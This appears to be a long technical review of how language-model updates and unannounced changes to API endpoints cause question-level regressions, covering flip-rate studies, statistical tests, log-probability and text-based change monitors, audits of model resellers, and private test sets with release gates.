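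To reduce these flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for the new model. The training pulls the adapted model towards the new version where it already predicts correctly and towards the old version where it does not. This reduced negative flips by 41%, to 6.1% of the questions, but accuracy also rose to 79.53%, so there were fewer errors of any kind. By the relative measure, the rate fell from 52% to 41%, a drop of only about a fifth.

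Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict which answers will flip when small open models are updated. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text added useful information more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely helped. All these signals require access to the model's internal numbers, so they are of little use for testing a commercial endpoint.

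### Three GPT models and 900 questions

Most of the studies of flips put each question to each version only once, which mixes real changes with random ones. Xu and Wu put 900 questions to each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times, collecting 135,000 responses between 30 July and 13 August 2026. They took 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard and 300 requests with exact instructions from IFBench. Requests for the same question differed only in the model name.

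In the table, a reliable change is a statistically significant shift of at least 20 points in a question's pass probability.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in score, points | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
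| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. In the second row, the score rose by 7.3 points even though performance fell reliably on 6 of the 100 problems. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels, they almost never found a reliable change in any row.

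That rules out random variation in the answers, but not changes in OpenAI's serving system. The researchers finished collecting answers from one model before starting on the next, so any change to that system during those two weeks would look like a difference between versions. They also chose benchmarks on which these models give variable answers, so the rates in the table are probably higher than they would be for everyday requests.

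Xu and Wu also report that comparing a single answer per version would have detected none of the 457 reliable changes. This is true by construction, because two single answers can never differ significantly. They also drew one answer per question at random from each version, which produced 175 negative flips. Of these, 87 were on questions that had reliably got worse, and 8 were on questions that had reliably improved. The draw missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses. A list of negative flips from one run is therefore a reasonable set of questions to examine further, but it will include many that have not reliably got worse and omit many that have.

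### The marking rule as part of the result

GPT-5.6 Sol scores lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench, but the gap nearly disappears under loose marking. A breakdown of 15,000 responses from each model confirms that the drop came from formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 585 fewer correct responses and made 581 more formatting errors, while the number of responses that were simply wrong rose by 6.

The right rule depends on what the reader needs to know. Strict marking estimates how often the model's answers will work in a program that needs a fixed format, while loose marking comes closer to measuring whether the model can do the task. Reporting both scores helps readers see whether a drop reflects a loss of formatting or of ability.

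In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, and its compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer.

### Two updates to small open models

Cacioli's earlier comparison of two Llama and two Qwen models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, also used repeated answers. Each model answered 500 questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times per question. The Llama update improved results on 66 physics questions for every 100 it made worse, and the Qwen update improved results on 80 law questions for every 100 it made worse. The two updates mostly affected different questions.

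In all, 21% of the questions counted as reliably changed for Llama and 28% for Qwen. The criterion was more lenient than Xu and Wu's. The reliable change index applies the same standard error to every question, and for Llama a shift of 2 correct answers in 10 was enough to count as reliable. On a question that both versions answer correctly half the time, chance alone produces a shift of at least 2 about half the time, so some of the changes that Cacioli calls reliable must be noise.

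The same caution applies to the finding that single-shot testing missed 179 of the 425 changed questions for Llama (42%). Of the 329 questions the test flagged, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. These false flags covered only about 5% of the unchanged questions, but Cacioli's summary mistakenly gives that share as 25%.

For Qwen, 306 questions improved and 254 deteriorated. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 299 changes in either direction, so the 254 deteriorations fell within the range expected by chance. The losses may still be real, because the shuffles appear to have swapped whole blocks of ten answers, which reverses the direction of a question's change without altering its size. Assigning directions to the 560 changed questions by coin toss gives the same limit of 299. The comparison therefore tests whether losses outnumber gains, which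 they usually will not in a model whose average rose. Half of Qwen's changed questions moved by 90 points or more, which is better evidence that many of the changes are real.

The limit for Llama has a different problem. Cacioli reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, or 591 changed questions, against a limit of 229. By the coin-toss calculation, however, a limit of 229 corresponds to 426 changed questions. That total appears elsewhere in the same paper and divides into about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations. Neither of those exceeds the limit, so the shuffles give no reason to trust Llama's loss in physics more than Qwen's loss in law.

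### Scattered changes and losses in a domain

Readers can easily mistake studies of changed questions for evidence that a model got worse at a subject. Suppose an update worsens a model's answers to 50 out of 1,000 questions, and that these 50 fall at random across 20 subjects with 50 questions each. The average subject contains 2.5 of them, but there is a better than even chance that at least one subject contains six or more. Someone who looked only at that subject might conclude that the update had made the model worse at it.

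To establish a regression in a domain, an evaluator needs to show that losses on individual questions outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. McNemar's test can show this when each question is answered once, and a permutation test on the pass probabilities can when each is answered repeatedly. The evaluator must also have chosen the domain beforehand or confirmed the regression on fresh questions. If the regression disappears under a different marking rule or a reworded prompt, the model's behaviour has changed but its ability may be intact. Performance in other domains must also remain stable, because otherwise the regression is part of a general decline.

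Of the two scores that fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, only the IFBench drop is statistically convincing. On IFBench, 40 questions got reliably worse and 20 got better, which has a one-sided p-value of about 0.007 if each direction was equally likely. Under the marking rule, however, this loss in instruction following was a loss of formatting. On the olympiad problems, 15 got worse and 9 got better, with a p-value of 0.15, so the result may apply only to those 100 problems.

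Splitting SuperGPQA by discipline does not reveal a clear loss either. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score fell in only 2 of the 13 disciplines, medicine and military science. Military science fell by 27.5 points but has just four questions. The two disciplines with more than 100 questions, science and engineering, stayed level or improved.

Cacioli's samples of 500 questions per subject are better suited to detecting targeted regressions. In both model families, the pattern of gains and losses differed between subjects, with p-values below 0.001. The updates therefore affected subjects unequally, but this doesn't show that any subject's overall score fell. If each subject had a quarter of the changed questions, the physics ratio would give a p-value of 0.01 to 0.02 and the law ratio about 0.10. Correcting for the four subjects tested would make the physics result borderline and the law result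 unconvincing.

Some statistical models cannot find such a loss at all. Xu and Wu describe a study of 18 GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, that used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its common form:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a, which is normally positive, determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each model has a single θ, so if θ rises from one version to the next, the predicted chance of a right answer rises on every question. The method can therefore describe overall progress but cannot represent a gain in law alongside a loss in physics. The study acknowledges that finding changes in both directions requires looking at the flips. An evaluator could also give each model a separate θ for each subject.

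### Business workflows

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (July 2026) provides the strongest evidence of a regression on one kind of work. The company compared GPT-5.5 with two variants of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, on 711 simulated office tasks from six industries. Each model tried every task five times. The models had to look up records, apply a policy and update a database, and a run succeeded only if the final database exactly matched one that an expert had specified.

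| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

All four declines were significant after correction for multiple tests, and they persisted when Toloka left out any one industry. But Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of AI agents. The exception was a customer-service test that also checks the final state of a database. Sol scored 85.1% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 93.9%. Sol's lower score on another organisation's test makes it less likely that the loss is specific to Toloka's tasks.

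Across the four comparisons, Toloka found 123 regressions, in which a task went from succeeding in at least four of five runs to succeeding in at most one, and 30 cases of the reverse. In 39 to 43 of the regressions, depending on the review, the new model took unnecessary actions, such as opening a duplicate support ticket. In another 30 or 31, it wrote a wrong value. In one run, it correctly calculated a refund of $662 but paid out $697. These two types account for 56% to 60% of the regressions, a little less than the "two-thirds" in Toloka's summary. Few of the regressions came from failing to find information.

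So the affected tasks share a way of working rather than a subject. The losses were also largest on moderately difficult tasks that other models usually completed, which suggests the problem is poor control over when to stop more than missing knowledge.

Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so it cannot rule out that a change in the serving system affected the results. Rerunning GPT-5.5 in July on even a few hundred tasks would have largely settled this. Toloka also runs its own evaluation platform, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public leaderboards miss things. However, it published its methods in unusual detail and listed five flaws in its own grading. Excluding the tasks affected by these flaws never changed a result by more than 0.2 points.

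Declines like this seem to be uncommon on Toloka's tasks. The company examined 11 other upgrades within model families, and all 11 improved. By contrast, *The Moving Target* (2026) tested open chat models for trustworthiness across 40 generation changes, and scores fell in 19 of them. Scores moved by 8.0 points on average, compared with about 2.2 expected from noise. This comparison is rough because the noise estimate ignores that both generations answered the same questions. The difference between 0 in 11 and 19 in 40 still suggests that no single base rate for regressions applies to every kind of task.

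### Medicine and peer review

Researchers in professional fields have repeated their own tests on later versions, usually with far fewer questions. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* gave GPT-4 the same 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and December 2024. With answer options shown, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7% (p = 0.027, McNemar's test). Without options, it rose from 68.1% to 81.7%, for which the paper gives a p-value of 1.00. That value cannot be right for a paired comparison, because the model had a net gain of 26 correct answers, and no combination of gains and losses that fits the two scores would give a p-value above about 0.01.

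Scores on different question formats can also move in opposite directions. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* tested ChatGPT on the same questions at the start, after 15 days and after 180 days. Of 51 yes-or-no questions, ChatGPT answered 47 correctly at first, then 46, then 50. Its performance on multiple-choice questions peaked on day 15 and ended below its starting level. A net gain of three yes-or-no answers is too small to establish an improvement, and it would not rule out a loss on multiple-choice questions.

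*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, a larger study, tested GPT-4 on judging patients' outcomes in a clinical trial. It compared the model's judgements in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025 using Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two occasions. Overall agreement, sensitivity (the share of real events that the model identified) and specificity (the share of non-events that it correctly ruled out) all differed significantly between the dates. Even an improvement partway through a trial that runs for years is a problem, because the model would judge early and late patients by different standards.

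Some professional tasks have no agreed right answer, so researchers can measure a change but not call it a loss. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked successive versions of Claude Opus to review the same 24 scientific papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, version 4.6 recommended accepting 92% of the papers and version 5.5 only 12%. Nineteen papers went from accept to reject and none went the other way. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of all 19 going from accept to reject would be about 1 in 500,000. The gap remained when the instructions and the software around the model were changed. A conference that relied on the older version would find the newer one much harsher, yet the newer version's acceptance rate was closer to the 30% in the instruction.

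## Continuous monitoring of live services

The provider of a live service can alter the serving system on any day without changing the model's name, so users often don't know when the model changed, unlike researchers who compare separately named versions. Testing every slice daily would catch many of the resulting losses, but it is expensive. The DailyBench project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

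Most continuous monitoring therefore starts with the easier task of detecting whether anything at all has changed at an endpoint. A monitor that only looks for change needs prompts whose answers shift when the system does, but it doesn't need difficult questions or correct answers.

### Log-probability tracking

The cheapest method comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). A model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability before picking one, and some endpoints return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. These carry far more information than the chosen token. If the probability of the most likely token falls from 62% to 60%, someone who sees only the chosen tokens would need thousands of requests to notice.

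The method has four steps:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this about ten times.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each batch, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Run a permutation test that shuffles the responses between the two batches many times.

Suppose the average for one token moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and the average for another from −1.20 to −1.13. The mean absolute difference is 0.05. If the shuffles rarely produce a difference above 0.01, the endpoint has probably changed. The averaging and shuffling are necessary because rounding errors make the log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed.

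A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because ordinary training and compression alter most of a model's weights, which affects its answer to almost any prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens, the longest did only about 1% better than the shortest.

### How small a change can a monitor detect?

To compare methods, the same researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies get 1 to 512 steps of extra training, some lose a share of their weights, and some have random noise added. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

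The table shows AUC, the chance that a test on a changed model gives a higher reading than a test on an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for sending each method's prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Prompts | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU subset | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
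| Model equality testing | 25 passages to continue | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking may be no more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It could also reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand. The smallest removal that the algebra questions could reliably detect was one weight in sixteen, and for model equality testing it was half the weights.

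A monitor that tests a live service every hour with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year, so a live service needs a much stricter threshold than a laboratory comparison. An AUC of 0.915 also does not mean that 91.5% of alarms are real.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

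They had no independent record of what the providers had done. In June and July 2025 they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Because the threshold is strict, most of the 37 are unlikely to be due to chance, but the causes remain unknown.

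Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights. Most of the endpoints served such models, which only partly explains the number. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined tracking, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years. Hosting companies evidently change how they serve a model even when its weights are public.

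### Comparing the text itself

Many endpoints return only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test for this case. The user collects several responses to each prompt from the endpoint, and several from a trusted reference, such as the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then computes:

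distance = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint's sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

If both samples come from the same system, responses are as similar across the samples as within them, so the distance is close to zero. With 10 responses to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compression and hidden watermarks. Its low score on TinyChange is consistent with this, since that benchmark includes much smaller changes.

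In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four Llama models and found that 11, including all four of Perplexity's, differed from the weights Meta published.

The choice of prompts affected which endpoints failed. The researchers tested 15 endpoints for the two smaller models on three kinds of prompt. Three failed on continuing Wikipedia passages, five on writing code, and five on following general instructions. Groq's copy of Llama 3.1 8B failed only on code. The responses to the Wikipedia prompts were also shorter, so subject matter may not fully explain the differences.

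### Inputs on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for monitoring text output with fewer tokens. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes outputs one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same token every time.

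Their theory explains why ties are so sensitive. A change to the weights shifts the score that the model gives each token. For a small change:

(signal-to-noise ratio)² = variance of the shifts in score / temperature²

The variance is taken over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If one token clearly leads, it takes nearly all the probability as the temperature falls, and the signal disappears because the variance shrinks faster than the squared temperature. If two tokens are tied for the lead, each keeps half the probability, so the variance normally stays above zero and dividing it by the tiny squared temperature makes the ratio very large.

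B3IT finds border inputs without any knowledge of the model. It sends short random inputs three times each and keeps those that don't get the same answer every time. It then collects 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs. At every check, it collects three new responses to each.

On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at that budget and 0.88 for $67. B3IT's $2.20 covers a complete test of 15 requests every hour, but the $0.14 for log-probability tracking covers only one request an hour. Running its complete ten-request test every hour would cost about $1.40, so the two methods are closer in price than the $2.20 and $0.14 figures suggest.

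The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how long they searched. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One of these, detected from a few tokens a day, matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

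B3IT doesn't work on endpoints that hide the start of the model's reasoning. It also needs control over the temperature, which the GPT models Xu and Wu tested don't allow.

### Auditing resellers

A relay is a company that resells access to other companies' models, and it can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model. Miao and colleagues audited relays with five prompts, each requiring a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so 50 answers to each prompt form a fingerprint. In tests on 16 models, which gave 240 possible substitutions, the fingerprints clearly separated honest service from a complete swap. For the four models whose costs the researchers calculated, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048.

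The audit also flagged relays that served the right model with different settings. When Miao and colleagues added a short instruction to DeepSeek Flash, such as a request for lower-case answers, the audit reported a mismatch at least 99% of the time. Model equality testing has the same weakness. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised 29 false alarms in 30 trials when the instructions, temperature and reference documents varied but the model stayed the same. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that when providers add their own instructions, model equality testing has a false alarm rate of 67%, compared with 7% for a test based on which software tools the model chooses.

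An alarm triggered by a new hidden instruction is false if the user only wants to know whether a relay has swapped the model. It can still matter to a user who is monitoring quality, because a hidden instruction can make the service worse, as Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short did in Claude Code.

Before accusing a relay of substitution, an auditor has to allow for legitimate differences in settings, which can remove most of a test's power. *API-TAIL* recalibrated model equality testing to tolerate a range of legitimate settings, and with 200 requests the test then had no power to detect a relay that diverted 10% of its traffic. API-TAIL's own method first adjusts for differences that affect all the responses, then counts individual responses that the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce. It detected 10% diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However,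 it needs the advertised model's weights, and it detected nothing in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for obscure numerical facts that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. Their method detected all 60 substitutions in the trials with altered settings and raised no false alarms. In an audit of six relay platforms, they flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, 6 of which were advertised as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and the researchers say that finding the cause of any mismatch would require independent evidence.

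### Change is not loss

None of these alarms shows whether the service got better or worse, or at what. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that sends 800 short requests at each check and accumulates the evidence with e-values. In December 2025 it raised an alarm for an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Nothing in the alarm suggests that the model had become worse at any task. Leshin and colleagues describe their monitor as complementary to tests of specific abilities.

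The size of a change also doesn't reliably show how much capability was lost. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and the distance explained only about 39% of the variation. Two endpoints can be far apart but have similar accuracy, for example when both fail nearly every problem but one writes faulty code and the other writes gibberish.

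Coverage is limited too. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

All three methods in the TinyChange comparison were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The benchmark used the same very low learning rate for both, so a commercial LoRA update might be larger and easier to detect.

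### Why a neutral prompt misses a conditional intervention

If a provider retrains a model to weaken it in biology, the weights change, and the model's answer to the prompt "x" will probably change too. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code, their test detected the change from continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Monitoring may therefore detect such a targeted regression even when the average benchmark score stays level.

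A conditional intervention is different. Suppose a provider adds a classifier that sends biology questions to a weaker model. For any prompt, the chance of a given answer is now:

new chance = (1 − r) × chance from the original model + r × chance from the fallback model

Here r is the probability that the classifier flags the prompt. For the letter "x", r should be zero, so every possible answer is as likely as before. The monitor will then raise an alarm no more often than it would for an unchanged service, however many requests it sends. So all the methods above would miss the intervention unless some of their prompts fall in the affected domain.

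This is an inference from how the methods work. The controlled experiments changed the system for every request or diverted requests at random, and none included a classifier that acts on one subject. The inference is still strong, because a statistical test cannot detect a change when the answers it compares are identical. Fang and colleagues warn that their estimates of how much traffic a relay diverts may not represent all its traffic if the diversion depends on content. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing to audit unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass applies only to the samples tested and does not certify faithful service.

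The two exceptions are when the classifier flags a neutral prompt by mistake and when the provider makes another change at the same time, such as adding a new general instruction. In the second case the monitor would raise an alarm, but the user could easily attribute it to the harmless change.

The obvious remedy is to monitor with prompts from the domains that matter, which is affordable where log probabilities are available. Sending one 30-token question from each of 50 slices every hour would cost about $45 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The user should test each slice separately and correct for the number of tests. Model equality testing averages the distance over all its prompts, so a change in one prompt out of 25 would shrink to a twenty-fifth of its size, just as an average score dilutes a loss. The Cauchy combination that Miao and colleagues use dilutes such concentrated evidence less.

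One question may not be enough, because a classifier that blocks advice on growing viruses might not flag a question about photosynthesis. The prompts have to resemble the requests the classifier flags, and an outsider may not know what those requests are.

### From an alarm to a test of each slice

Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking as a frequent first check that triggers a fuller investigation. As a rough example, suppose a user cares about 20 slices and wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss in any one of them, with a 10% flip rate and a Bonferroni correction. That takes about 530 questions per slice, or 10,600 in all. If each question uses 300 tokens and each answer 200, one full run costs about $35 at GPT-4.1 prices, and daily runs would cost almost $13,000 a year. If the user ran the test only after an alarm, and alarms came 0.86 times a year as in the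 field study, the annual cost would be about $30 plus the cost of a baseline. Running fewer tests would also produce fewer false alarms.

The user should run the full set of questions when monitoring begins and store every dated answer as a baseline, because the old model usually cannot be queried once the provider has replaced it. After an alarm, the user runs the same questions again and applies McNemar's test to each slice. If the monitor shows several changes since the baseline, the comparison measures their combined effect. To measure them separately, the user needs a new baseline after each change.

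A user can compare the date of the alarm with the provider's changelog and with other users' first complaints. The date also indicates which of the user's own records come from before the change.

A user who runs the full test only after an alarm will never check for losses that don't set one off, such as a fallback triggered by a single subject. Four scheduled runs a year would add about $140 to the annual cost and could catch such a loss within about three months, if the test includes the kind of request affected.

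## Private test sets, release checks and canary tasks

A user who wants to know whether a change to an endpoint has harmed their work needs a private test set of questions taken from that work.

### Building the set

The best source of tasks is the log of real requests. A firm should sample the log at random, because people who choose from memory tend to pick unusual cases and recent failures. It can then add more examples of rare tasks where a mistake would be expensive. It should label every task by type, language, length and output format before it sees any results, so it knows how many slices it will test.

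Each task needs an answer that a program can check, such as a number, a set of required fields or code that must pass tests. But automatic checks miss some faults. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. A firm should therefore also have people compare a sample of old and new answers without knowing which version produced each one.

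The firm should keep some of the tasks, perhaps a third, out of everyday use. Developers usually adjust their prompts until the current model does well on the regular test questions, so a new version can look worse on those questions than it really is. The held-out tasks don't have this bias because developers haven't adjusted their prompts to them.

Finally, the firm should store every response with its date, model ID, settings and prompt. It can then re-mark old answers if it finds a mistake in its marking rule. While the old snapshot is available, the firm should run it beside the new one. If the old snapshot now does worse than it did before, a drop in the new version's score is more likely to come from the serving system or the firm's software than from the new version itself. Toloka's comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 lacked this check.

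### What 2,000 calls can detect

Suppose a firm uses a model for five types of task: summarising contracts, reading invoices, answering customers, writing database queries and translating. It can make 2,000 calls for each comparison, 1,000 to the old version and 1,000 to the new. That allows 200 questions per task type, each answered once by each version.

If both versions are right about 80% of the time, Wang's rule of thumb gives a flip rate of 16%. With a Bonferroni correction for five types and 80% power, the smallest detectable drop is:

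(2.33 + 0.84) × √(0.16 / 200) = 0.09, or 9 points

A 9-point drop in one type lowers the total score by only 1.8 points. A test of the total score on all 1,000 questions would detect that drop about 41% of the time, even if no improvement in the other four types offset it.

Writing 1,000 good questions is a lot of work, so the firm might write fewer and ask each one several times. The next table assumes that a quarter of the variance comes from real differences between questions in how much their scores changed, and the rest from randomness in the answers.

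| Questions per type | Answers per question from each version | Smallest detectable drop |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 9 points |
| 100 | 2 | 10 points |
| 40 | 5 | 13 points |
| 20 | 10 | 16 points |

Halving the number of questions raises the smallest detectable drop by only one point, which is worthwhile if experts have to write the questions. The firm can also use more questions for the types that matter most. With 500 questions on invoices and 125 on each of the other types, it could detect a drop of about 6 points in invoices and 11 in the others.

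Because the firm chose the five types in advance, it can act on an alarm in any of them. If it notices only afterwards that most failures are in Polish invoices, it needs to test that pattern on held-out tasks.

### Why ordinary regression testing fails

Programmers use regression tests to check that a change to their software has not broken something that used to work. A single failed test usually means there is a bug. With language models, however, some answers go from right to wrong at almost every update.

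Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested model updates on toxic comment detection. They gave five OpenAI models 1,000 comments from the web and 174 discussions from GitHub, using four prompts. They treated every pair of an older and a newer model as an update, which produced 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and by more than 5 points in 33.

That figure includes jumps across several versions. A firm that took every upgrade would see only the changes between consecutive releases, where accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons. Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. A firm with 1,000 test cases would face about 109 new failures at a typical update, too many to treat each one as a bug.

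The total score is not a good alternative, because it depends very little on how well a model recognises toxic comments. Only 41 of the 1,000 web comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the models.

Ma and colleagues recommend testing slices of the data and raising an alarm when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. In the GitHub data, 90% of the losses were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. Losses also seemed more common when the toxicity concerned politics or someone's code. The evidence for this last pattern is weak because the researchers give no significance test and their percentages (33.3%, 33.3% and 66.7%) suggest few cases.

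They also recommend recording the prompt version along with the model version. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, accuracy on web comments fell by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but rose by 4.1 points with a prompt that included two examples. A firm that sees a drop should try a few other prompts before concluding that the model has lost an ability.

They also found that in 63.8% of the losses, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeats of the question. A firm that saved money by dropping questions with stable answers could therefore miss many real losses.

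### Blocking a release by slice

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a formal procedure for firms that use a model. A firm writes down the behaviour it requires, groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and adopts an update only when every group meets its threshold. They call this final check a compatibility gate. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, produce correctly formatted output every time and never write code that fails a security check.

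The researchers tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Results were stable for password and database functions but varied more between models on tasks that required structured output. One database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4, then failed one the next day. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced change in the service, but with so few runs, chance explains it at least as well.

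Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and those thresholds can give unreliable results. If each group has 100 prompts, a model that formats 99% of its output correctly would fail the 100% requirement about 63% of the time, and a model whose true pass rate on database code is 96% would fail the 95% threshold about 37% of the time. Passing isn't conclusive either, since 100 correct outputs are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

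A cap on the number of failures has the same weakness. Vladimir's *Your model migration passed. Here's what the aggregate didn't show* gives an example with 25 tasks and a gate that allows at most two to get worse. The new version used 65% fewer tokens, which looked like a saving, but 10 tasks got worse because it cut its longer answers short. The article promotes Kalibra, a tool for such comparisons, and the failure it describes is plausible. But if each task ran once per version and had an 80% chance of passing, the same gate would block an unchanged model about 79% of the time.

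It is better to compare the two versions on the same questions and to set the largest acceptable loss, the margin, in advance. A gate that blocks an update only when there is significant evidence of a loss lets small losses through. A non-inferiority test is stricter because it passes an update only when there is significant evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin. With 200 questions per type and a 16% flip rate, the margin would have to be about 7 points for an equally good version to pass this test 80% of the time.

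Whether a check finds a regression also depends on the baseline. In *Fable 5 is back*, Mercor reran a set of tests after Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier. The model scored 54.8% on software tasks, about 10 points lower than in June, while its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed. It was still 9.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. A firm moving from Opus 4.8 would therefore have seen an improvement, even though the same results would have been a targeted regression for a firm that had used Fable 5 in June.

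### Canary tasks

A full test is too expensive to run every hour. A canary task is a small fixed task that a program runs repeatedly to give early warning, as canaries once warned miners of gas. A canary string, which is unrelated, is a random code that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can use the code to keep those files out of training data, and a model that can complete it has probably trained on them.

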